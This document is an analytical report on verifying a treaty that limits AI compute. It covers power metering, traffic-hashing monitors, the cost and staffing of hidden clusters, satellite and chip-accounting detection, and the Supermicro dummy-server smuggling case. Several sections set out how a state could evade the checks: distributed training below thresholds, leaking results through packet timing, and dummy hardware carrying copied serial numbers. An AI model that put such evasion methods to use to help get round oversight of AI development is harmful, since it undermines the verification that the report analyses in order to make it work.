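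The second version estimates the number of operations from the energy the chips used. The conversion depends on the type of calculation, the amount of data moving to and from memory, the clock speed, the temperature and the wear on the chip. Training software often repeats calculations to avoid fetching stored results, so the hardware performs more operations than training requires. The verifier could limit how much repetition a state may claim, but banning repetition would make honest training less efficient.

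In the third version, the verifier checks whether power use over time matches the declared work. Kimpson's experiment with disguised training shows that this can work well on one chip when the rules allow only idling and inference. Ansari reports that classifiers using power, network and processor data recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody had systematically tested them against operators trying to evade detection.

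To match patterns, the verifier needs a reference it can trust. If it runs the declared work on another chip of the same model, a hidden feature in the design could distort the reference as well. The verifier could instead ask the state to convert the software to run on a different make of chip, or calculate the expected pattern from a theoretical model. It could also simulate the chip, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that simulation takes around 10,000 times as much computing, so this would be practical only for very small pieces of work.

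The meters themselves add errors. A few standard meters can measure a whole data centre, but they also count electricity used for cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip is more precise but may require changes to the server. Nvidia was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone, so metering every chip could mean making and installing millions of sensors. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

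These margins matter more in a large fleet. Gaining 10,000 H100-equivalents from 500,000 declared chips takes only 2% of their capacity. Even under the tightest restrictions that Kimpson, Baker and Graham considered, 5.9% of capacity could stay hidden, or 29,500 H100-equivalents. Accounting can limit how much a state gains from its declared chips, but with margins like these it cannot rule out a violation of 10,000 H100-equivalents. The state could exploit this gap without substituting any chips.

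Accounting also works poorly against dummies that the state declares as idle. If they draw as much power as an idle chip, the power readings match the declaration. A surprise benchmark would expose them much more easily.

### Monitoring without a jointly trusted chip

Monitoring devices contain chips of their own. The verifier may fear that the state has tampered with them, while the state may fear that they are being used to steal its secrets. Cankaya and colleagues propose a system in which the two sides do not have to trust the same processor.

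A device on every data link between a data centre and the outside world calculates hashes of the traffic, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the state keeps the data. Later, the verifier can pick some of the hashes and require the state to send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there would re-run the work and check whether it produces the same output.

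Optical splitters, which copy a light signal without software, let the state see everything the device sends to the verifier. The state can calculate the same hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving.

The state might try to smuggle out results in the timing of data packets or in unused parts of their headers. To prevent this, the device changes the timing and overwrites the unused parts with random numbers. Both sides contribute to these numbers, and each must commit to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither can use the numbers to send a message.

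Cankaya and colleagues designed the system for data centres with 100,000 or more AI chips. They estimate that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

A counterfeit chip could still run a hidden job under this system, but the results would have to leave the data centre without creating traffic that the state could not explain. The system's effectiveness therefore depends on how fast data can leak out unnoticed. A one-terabyte model would take about 32 years to leak out at a kilobyte per second, but only 12 days at a megabyte per second. A written summary of research findings could leak out in minutes even at the slower rate.

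Exact re-runs matter because small, unexplained differences in a model's output could carry hidden data. AI models often give slightly different outputs when repeating a job, partly because of rounding. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to repeating inference exactly and conclude that engineers could remove all of them with fairly simple methods.

Inspectors could look for the hidden job itself with devices on the links inside a cluster, but these devices would have to handle far more data. According to Baker and colleagues, links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the devices could keep only random samples. Links between individual chips are faster still, and tapping them would require changes to proprietary hardware.

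Cankaya and colleagues also assume that guards or cameras would stop anyone from carrying a storage drive out of the building or installing a secret transmitter. Their proposal covers only data centres that the verifier knows about.

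## What running an undeclared cluster would take

Inspectors cannot test chips they don't know about. An undeclared cluster also doesn't have to run declared work as cover, so all of its computing can go to the forbidden purpose. To run one, a state must obtain chips and then house, power and connect them. It must also staff the project and use what the cluster produces. More people learn about the cluster at each of these steps.

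### Where the chips could come from

A state could leave chips out of its first declaration, divert them from declared sites or shipments, under-report what its factories make, or build an undeclared factory.

Leaving existing chips out of the declaration is probably easiest, because the verifier starts without a trusted record to check the declaration against. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database built from satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. Chip ownership is better documented than location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public data link 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. They expect researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they would fill 100 clusters of 10,000 chips.

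Governments could narrow this gap. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring owners to report clusters of more than 16 H100s, examining distributors' sales records and interviewing technicians who know how to build data centres. But in the inspected state, the government using these powers would be the one suspected of cheating. A foreign seller's records would help the verifier more, though they would not cover chips the state made itself.

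A state can leave chips out of its declaration only at the start of an agreement. Once the verifier has a baseline and monitors production, every new chip has a factory record, so the state can keep the chips it has already hidden but cannot add to them by leaving more out. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, if control of new chips works, the verifier needs to search for hidden capacity only when a state joins.

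The agreement could keep hidden chips useful for longer. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) assumes that the computing a dollar buys would grow by 6% a year under a strict treaty, compared with 37% now. Chips hidden on the treaty's first day would therefore fall behind the newest hardware much more slowly.

Diversion remains possible throughout the agreement, but it involves chips that the verifier already knows about. A cheater who takes them from a declared site has to leave dummies behind and give up the work the chips were doing there. Taking them from a shipment, as smugglers do, risks discovery by the carrier, customs officers or the intended buyer. Rahman notes that if chips had to report their locations, the authorities would be alerted when a large number stopped reporting.

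To under-report output, a state needs to control a declared factory and keep the workers who make, test and package the chips silent. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips, few enough for inspectors to monitor continuously. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors could catch a false count by checking it against the memory maker's delivery records.

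The number of chips a state would have to hide depends on which chip it uses. By Rahman's figures, a state that relied on the Ascend 910C, made by the Chinese company Huawei, would need about 16,500 of them to match 10,000 H100s. At $26,000 each, the Ascend chips would cost about $430 million.

Building an undeclared factory is the hardest way to get chips for an undeclared cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can build one for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide. It would also need ASML's lithography machines. Scher and Thiergart think tracking such equipment could prevent covert production for years, although they warn highly capable AI might help a state find another way to make chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even if simpler factories became useful, these would still be larger and easier to find than the clusters they supplied.

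### Buildings, power and cooling

The computers take up little space. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, and 100 in a 12-metre container. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, an ordinary data centre in the United States costs $8 million to $12 million per megawatt to build, excluding the computers. Its estimate for China works out at about $6 million.

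Baker and colleagues expect that a data centre built underground, or disguised as another kind of facility, would cost more and need more accomplices than an ordinary one, but they do not estimate the extra cost. An underwater site would involve specialists who are easier to identify. Teague and colleagues estimate that only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure vessels, and that perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. Even on land, builders and equipment suppliers would know about the site, and Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' documents to look for hidden data centres.

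In 2024, Scher and Thiergart calculated that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use. They considered this too little to be a useful sign of a secret data centre. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips and draw 120 megawatts in total.

Newer chips need less power for the same computing. The GB200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, draws 1,200 watts per chip and the H100 draws 700, according to the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. Rahman lists a rack of 72 GB200s at 162,000 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which equals about 164 H100s per rack, or nearly 2.3 per chip. A site would therefore need about 2,200 GB200s to match 5,000 H100s.

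The total power also depends on how much is added for everything besides the chips. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 6 megawatts is about 1.7 times what the chips use. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 facility at its peak uses 2.44 times as much power as its chips, including the rest of the servers, the network, cooling and electrical losses.

| Hardware for 5,000 H100-equivalents | Chips alone | Total at 1.7 times | Total at 2.44 times |
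|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 H100s | 3.5 MW | 6.0 MW | 8.5 MW |
| About 2,200 GB200 chips | 2.6 MW | 4.5 MW | 6.4 MW |

With either multiplier, the newer chips need about a quarter less power. Twenty sites would draw 90 megawatts at the lower multiplier or about 129 at the higher one. A chart from the bank MUFG (2026) lists Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chip at 2,300 watts. A Rubin chip would have to do the 16-bit work of more than about 4.4 H100s to use less power than the GB200 for the same work.

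The newer hardware is harder to cool. One GB200 rack draws about 132 kilowatts by Epoch AI's ratios. MUFG notes that Blackwell and Rubin chips require liquid cooling. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that liquid cooling might make a site recognisable but think a state could hide the difference fairly easily.

An electricity company would see the load of any site connected to its grid, but a state may have other sources of power, such as naval reactors. The United States has at least 100 of these, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, according to Scher and Thiergart.

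### One site or many

Satellite searches are much less reliable at finding sites that draw less than about 10 megawatts, which gives a state a reason to split a large cluster. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a state trains one model across 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, which costs 30% more than training it at one site. They assumed the 30% figure to show that a state could afford a substantial extra cost.

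Chips in an ordinary training run exchange results over very fast connections after every step. With newer methods, such as the DiLoCo family of algorithms, each site can train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. The sites send far less data, but they waste some computing because the copies drift apart and averaging them loses part of what each has learned.

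Rahman built a simulator to estimate these losses under severe restrictions. Each site could have at most 16 H100-equivalents, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and an internet connection of 100 megabits per second. Training could take up to about two years. The simulator calculates

effective computing = raw computing × efficiency

where efficiency is the fraction left after the losses from spreading out the work. A second adjustment accounts for model size. Small sites have too little memory for a large model, so they may spend a huge amount of computing on a small one, which gains less from it. The last column of the table gives the computing that a well-designed run in one place would need to produce an equally good model.

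| Effective computing | Sites | Efficiency | Hardware cost | Equivalent in one place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 80% | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 37% | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 625 | 15% | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 39% | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Most of the efficiency loss comes from averaging many copies of the model. In the largest run, pairs of sites share one copy, which improves efficiency, but the model is still far too small for the amount of computing used to train it. That run costs over 100 times as much as the one at 10²⁵ FLOP but yields only about three times as much effective computing.

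Slower connections raise the hardware cost. The hardware for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $13 million with connections of one gigabit per second, $31 million at 100 megabits per second and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second.

These figures are far larger than anything yet demonstrated. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/200 of the compute of the largest run in the table. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated them to up to 250 times as many. The simulator also assumes that the state has enough training data and that all sites finish each round together. Rahman considers it well supported that such runs could exceed the proposed thresholds, but treats the exact figures for the largest runs as uncertain.

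The simulator gives some support to Scher and Thiergart's 30%. Rahman estimates that 16 sites with gigabit connections would be 82% efficient, so a state would need about 23% more computing than it would at a single site. But each of those sites has only 16 chips. A site with 5,000 would finish its share of the work much faster, so it would need a much faster connection. A state could probably provide one. Google has trained a Gemini model across several data centres, and Rahman cites an earlier analysis that found it technically feasible to link 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable.

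Splitting a cluster across sites makes it harder to obtain enough chips. At 37% efficiency, the state needs 2.7 times as many as it would at one site. Rahman therefore thinks a chip registry with location checks would be especially effective against distributed training. But many chips already in use cannot support such checks, and a state could combine old, unregistered chips with newer ones in the same run.

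Rahman also recommends surprise inspections, whistleblower programmes and a limit on memory. The proposed thresholds are based only on computing speed, so a site can stay below them while having enough memory for a much larger model. Requiring any site with more memory than 16 H100s to register would raise the cost of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP by roughly half. The state would need about five times as many sites to achieve the same model quality.

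Rahman rates the registry, inspections and memory limit as moderately effective against a state, and whistleblower programmes as weak, because a programme run by one country cannot easily reach insiders in another. Rahman advises against limiting internet speeds because this would burden everyone else, and against monitoring traffic because a capable evader could disguise it.

### The people who would know

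Baker and colleagues counted hundreds of named contributors to large models, but that count probably excludes many of the people who build and maintain data centres or work for suppliers. Some of these workers would have to keep visiting a hidden site. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would have nearly five a day. Software can handle some interruptions, but others require a technician to reconnect a part or clean a fibre-optic cable.

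A small, carefully chosen crew could run one secure facility, but hundreds of sites would require many more people to buy, install and repair equipment. Rahman points out that any of them could report the violation. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well whistleblower programmes would work, partly because a state could vet and watch its staff closely.

Even if AI replaced some of the engineers, Baker and colleagues expect that a project would still need human leaders and people to build and maintain the data centres. They also suggest requiring developers to train engineering AIs to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it would know about the project.

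### What 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost

SemiAnalysis estimates that a typical large cloud company pays about $3.9 million for a GB200 rack, including networking and storage. The state would need about 61 racks. Epoch AI estimates that the building, land, power equipment and cooling cost $14 million per megawatt used by the servers. The servers would draw about 8.1 megawatts, and the whole facility would draw 12.9 megawatts at its peak. The electricity price below, 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, is the American industrial average that Epoch AI uses in its cost model. The staffing figures are assumptions.

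| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, networking and storage | 61 racks at $3.9 million | $238 million |
| Building, land, power equipment and cooling | 8.1 MW at $14 million | $113 million |
| Electricity for half a year | 12.9 MW running constantly | $5 million |
| Staff for a year | 300 people at $300,000 each | $90 million |
| Total | | about $450 million |

These are prices for a lawful buyer working openly. If secrecy doubled the cost of both the hardware and the building, the total would be about $800 million. If the state used chips it had left out of its first declaration, it would already have paid for most of the hardware, and new spending could fall to around $210 million.

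The cluster would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in half a year if it ran at half its theoretical speed. Rahman estimates that reaching 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 16-chip sites would take 2,880 sites and $2.3 billion of hardware, about ten times what the 61 racks cost. Spreading the chips that thinly would make sense only if the verifier could find sites much smaller than those in Scher and Thiergart's example.

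Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on an AI project and possibly billions more on evading verification, so $450 million would not deter it. The payments could still expose the project. Baker and colleagues suggest auditing organisations' finances to check that the money is accounted for, although a state could forge the documents. Rahman considers purchases on this scale easy to detect when private companies make them in a market economy. A government that can hide spending in a secret budget would be harder to catch.

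### Using the results

A trained model is useful only when it runs, which takes more computing. Rahman cites an estimate that the computing used to run a model over its lifetime is generally within a factor of ten of the computing used to train it. The state would therefore have to keep the cluster hidden after training ended or run the model on declared chips, whose use the verifier checks.

Baker and colleagues note that unexplained economic, scientific or military progress could also suggest that a state has a forbidden model. But it might be hard to tell whether the progress came from such a model, a permitted one or ordinary research, and the evidence might appear only after the model had caused harm or given the state an unfair advantage.

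A state could delay discovery by using the model inside one organisation, for example to speed up its own AI research. If it wanted the model to help its armed forces or wider economy, many more people would have to use it, and some might ask where it came from.

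## How undeclared clusters are found and where detection fails

Inspectors can sample declared chips from a list, but they have to search for an undeclared cluster because it isn't on one. If a search finds nothing, the state may have no such cluster, or the search may have missed it.

How much an empty search proves depends on how good the search was. Suppose the verifier starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a state has a hidden cluster. If the search would find 90% of such clusters, finding nothing lowers that chance to

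(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

If the search would find only 30% of them, the chance falls only to 15%. With sampling, the verifier knows how much each extra test adds, but with a search it has to estimate its chance of success, usually by trying its methods on data centres it already knows about. A site that a state has tried to hide may be much harder to find.

A verifier can search for the site of an undeclared cluster using satellites, aircraft, electricity records and informants. This can find a cluster whatever the source of its chips. The verifier can also compare the number of chips that factories have made with the number it has located, which can show that chips are missing but not where they are.

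### What a data centre looks like from outside

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group maps AI data centres, three features together distinguish them from warehouses and factories in satellite images: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings' design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

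These signs fade as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the cooling equipment that a site would typically need at three sizes.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices |
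| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

The largest of these sites stands out because it has unusually heavy cooling for its building, which only has to be about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A site a tenth the size of the largest can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital.

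Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. Detection depends on how much power a site uses, so this threshold in H100-equivalents will rise as chips become more efficient. A 10-megawatt site could hold about a third more computing capacity with GB200s than with H100s.

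Cooling isn't always easy to see, even at large sites. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack, but a state could still choose it and accept a larger building.

### The test behind the 10-megawatt figure

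The 10-megawatt limit comes largely from one test of a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to find data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

The sample therefore had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. A state that splits its cluster could build sites in this untested range. Each of the 20 linked sites in Scher and Thiergart's example draws about 6 megawatts.

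Four misses are also too few to show that small sites can't be detected. A program that detects half of them would miss four in a row about one time in 16. Finding ten out of ten large sites would similarly be weak evidence that large sites are always found, since a program that finds 80% of them would get that result about one time in nine.

A verifier needs to know how often a detection program raises false alarms, as well as what proportion of data centres it finds. A program that wrongly flagged one building in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false leads for every million buildings, and someone would have to follow them up. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using satellites as a first filter and confirming the results with other evidence. They acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis. It shows that detection is possible at about 10 megawatts, but it doesn't establish the smallest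 detectable site, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

### When a state hides the site

These limits assume that nobody is hiding the site. If a state is trying to hide it, Koopmanschap and Barten think the verifier cannot rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest of these would be difficult to conceal. They stress that the range is very uncertain because there has been little research on deliberate concealment.

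An operator could hide a cluster in a building where its equipment looks normal. Cooling towers that would stand out on a small building would attract little attention on a large factory. A cryptocurrency mine would hide a cluster even better, since it is already full of computers that run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 such mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. That is enough to power about 75,000 H100-equivalents per mine.

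Data centres draw a high, steady load, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. But some factories, telephone exchanges and refrigerated buildings also have steady loads, which weakens electricity records as evidence. A 2023 estimate, probably too low, put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. Investigators could check that many sites, but a 100-kilowatt site would be one of millions of commercial customers with similar loads. Investigators would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which an inspected state could prevent.

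Aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimetres across and view buildings from the side, but the state can close its airspace to them. Satellites don't need the state's permission, and they can also record construction. Epoch AI uses free, frequently updated satellite images to see when builders clear land and put on roofs. A new underground site might be easiest to spot while workers are digging it, and a verifier that became suspicious later could check old images. Converting an existing building would leave less to see.

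A hidden room in a declared data centre is hard to detect from above, because the verifier already expects to see cooling equipment and a large power supply there. Epoch AI estimates how much power a site's computers use from features such as the number and size of its cooling fans. About 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. For an estimate of 200 megawatts, that range is 143 to 280. A hidden room using an extra 10 megawatts would be far too small to notice, so inspectors would have to find it from inside or meter the site's electricity.

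Using several methods helps most when they don't fail for the same reason. If three methods would each find 40% of hidden clusters, and their failures were unrelated, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.6³ = 78%

Moving a cluster underground would hide it from both satellites and aircraft. Adding another kind of camera would then help less than noticing that chips are missing or getting a tip from a staff member.

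### How much of the world's AI compute outsiders have located

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total, which is based on estimates of chip sales, is also uncertain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes an earlier public dataset of more than 500 systems that captured only an estimated 10–20% of existing AI supercomputers, although the two percentages are not directly comparable.

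The other 54% isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent data centres, most of them in the United States, and says that many sites below 100 megawatts may be missing. By Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion, 100 megawatts is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a cheater would probably choose a cluster size that Epoch AI is most likely to miss.

A verifier also can't treat 46% as its chance of finding a secret cluster. Epoch AI learns about most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and then checks permits and images. In the United States, for example, backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, which often shows how much power they can supply. A state running a secret project could keep it out of the news and withhold the permits. The database is more useful for checking a declaration, since inspectors could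 ask about any mapped site that the state had left out.

### Accounting for chips

Chip accounting works like a stock check:

missing chips = chips made − chips located − chips destroyed

In Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for 2026, 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips made are traced to an owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Further work might fail to trace about a million chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

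If the verifier's accounts could be wrong by a million chips, a state could hide up to a million without creating a gap larger than ordinary mistakes would explain. An error of 1% in the production figure would be 202,000 chips, enough for 20 clusters of 10,000. To rule out even one such cluster from the accounts alone, the verifier would need figures accurate to 0.05%.

Estimates for a single state can be just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity were smuggled to China through 2025 (90% interval). The range is wide because much smuggling goes undetected.

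Ownership records also don't establish where chips are. A company controlled by the inspected state could be the recorded owner of 50,000 chips and keep 10,000 of them at a secret site. To detect this, inspectors would have to visit and test a sample of the chips. Any dummy chip that passed the test would be counted as real, so the total would still match the records.

Owners could also cheat by reporting working chips as scrapped. If AI chips lasted about five years, owners would retire roughly 4 million of the 20.2 million each year. Falsely reporting 1% of that number as scrapped would free about 40,000 chips a year for undeclared use. The verifier would therefore need to see scrapped chips before removing them from its records.

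Monitoring chip production would keep new errors out of the accounts, but it would not correct errors in the initial count. The undeclared cluster would shrink as chips hidden at the start wore out, unless the state found replacements, but this shrinkage would do little to stop a training run that takes half a year.

### People who might reveal a cluster

Many proposals would supplement satellites and chip counts with human sources. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include satellite surveillance, five include whistleblower protections, and four include interviews or human intelligence. Two would monitor where AI researchers work, which might reveal that a group of specialists had left their jobs for an unknown project. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes whistleblower protections as a way for employees to give credible evidence about their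 employers' claims.

The number of people involved matters because one is enough to expose the cluster. If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of alerting the verifier during a year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Nobody has measured *p* for a secret AI project, so the values below are only illustrations.

| People who know | Chance of exposure if *p* is 0.1% | Chance of exposure if *p* is 0.5% |
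|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 14% |
| 300 | 26% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |

At the higher value of *p*, a staff of 300, as in the earlier cost estimate, would have a 78% chance of exposing the project. If AI did most of the engineering and the staff fell to 30, the chance would drop to 14%. Automation could therefore weaken this check considerably.

However, people's decisions to report a cluster may not be independent. If a state's vetting and surveillance worked on everyone, a large workforce would add little risk of exposure. Staff might also not realise what they were working on, or might have no safe way to contact the verifier. Interviews could help staff who lack a safe way to make contact, if inspectors chose whom to interview and spoke to them in private.

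A verifier also has to decide whether to believe a report. An employee might be mistaken, and a rival government could invent a witness. A tip is much more useful when it includes something inspectors can check, such as an address or a batch of serial numbers.

Smaller sites tend to offer fewer human sources as well as fainter physical signs. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that such sites employ fewer people and leave fewer public traces. It is hard to judge from public information how far espionage could make up for this.

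### Estimates of how much a state could hide

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, comes with the most ambitious attempt to estimate the size of a covert project. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four co-authors imagine the United States and China agreeing to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until 2040, and consider how China might keep some chips out of the agreement.

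The AI Futures Project estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, though the United States might still have grounds for suspicion. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement begins, that it is competent at hiding them, and that the United States is competent at carrying out the plan's policies.

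In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval would run from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median estimate was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project. One branch of the scenario uses about 500,000.

Today's stock of chips is much smaller, at 20.2 million by Koopmanschap and Barten's count. The same percentages of that stock would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. The percentages might not hold under a different agreement, but even the low end would be enough for two clusters of 10,000 chips.

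A covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would probably make slow progress because it would have only 1/400 of the world's computing power. Better algorithms leaked from the open projects could narrow the gap. The plan therefore relies more on adding chips than on improving algorithms, since a covert project can copy an idea more easily than it can acquire hardware.

They also expect the verifier to have more chances to find the project after the chips disappear. By 2040 in the scenario, governments are very confident that no covert project exists, thanks to better lie detectors and ways of checking AI work without exposing secrets. The authors think discovery would be very likely even without these technologies, but are less sure of it.

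The longer a cluster operates, the more likely the verifier is to find it. If the verifier had a 20% chance of finding a cluster each year, it would have about an 11% chance over half a year and an 89% chance over ten years. A state that wanted one training run could finish it and shut the cluster down before detection became likely, but a state that wanted a lasting secret programme would face the risk every year.

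In *Plan A*, a post proposing further research, Larsen (2026) writes that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Larsen thinks more work could significantly improve the analysis.

In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the scenario, one commenter proposed dismantling the chip industry instead, and guessed that espionage would then have a better than 70% chance of uncovering a covert project. One of the scenario's authors replied that 100,000 hidden GPUs would give a state little advantage in a world full of declared chips, but might give it a large one if everyone else had stopped making chips. The commenter thought that abundant declared chips could make matters worse, because a state that had secretly built an AI could seize some of them to run it on a much larger scale. The author did not think the answer was obvious.

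## How smugglers have used stand-in hardware to hide missing chips

The closest evidence of how a state might cheat on an AI compute agreement comes from US export controls. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and smugglers have sent large numbers there anyway. Some smugglers had to convince inspectors that the chips were still in Southeast Asia.

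### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's, or enough for 66 clusters of 10,000 each. It is also twice the highest share that the AI Futures Project estimated China could hide from an agreement. But the smugglers faced less scrutiny than a country cheating on an agreement would, because no foreign inspectors visit Chinese data centres to look for smuggled chips.

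Epoch AI's estimate combines two models. One starts with 12 cases of alleged diversion, taken from indictments and press investigations and covering about 157,000 chips (about 282,000 H100-equivalents). Epoch AI reduces this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scales the result up to account for unreported smuggling.

The other model starts from the Chinese resale market and multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that buyers obtained without these sellers. Nearly every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so the two models should give similar answers, and they do, with medians of about 530,000 H100-equivalents from the diversion cases and about 700,000 from the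 resale market.

The diversion model depends heavily on the share of smuggling that has been detected, which nobody can measure directly. Epoch AI uses a median of 25%, influenced by detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments.

To see how much this matters, suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really did reach China.

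| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 187,500 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1,500,000 |

The diversion model's 90% interval is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate could account for almost all of its width. Epoch AI gives two different ranges for that rate, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote.

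Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up 89% of the alleged H100-equivalents. If either allegation is badly wrong, the starting figure would change a lot. Other researchers' estimates are similar but provide limited support. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk built on an earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the same work.

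### The dummy servers in the Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds AI servers. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant.

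The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a Southeast Asian company, referred to as Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors say a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, but allows that only half of the servers may have reached China.

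According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the purchases eventually led Supermicro's compliance team to put shipments on hold and start audits. Company-1 then had to show auditors servers that it no longer had.

Prosecutors allege that the conspirators used thousands of dummy servers, non-working physical replicas of Supermicro's machines, to stand in for missing ones. They displayed some of these in a rented warehouse for a company audit in August 2025. Before an inspection by the US Department of Commerce that December, Sun and a broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies again. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, then packing the dummies in Supermicro's own boxes.

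An inspector with a list of what Company-1 had bought would expect to find those serial numbers in the warehouse, so a dummy with the right stickers could pass for a server that was already in China. Scher and Thiergart warned about this weakness, and exploiting it took no technical skill.

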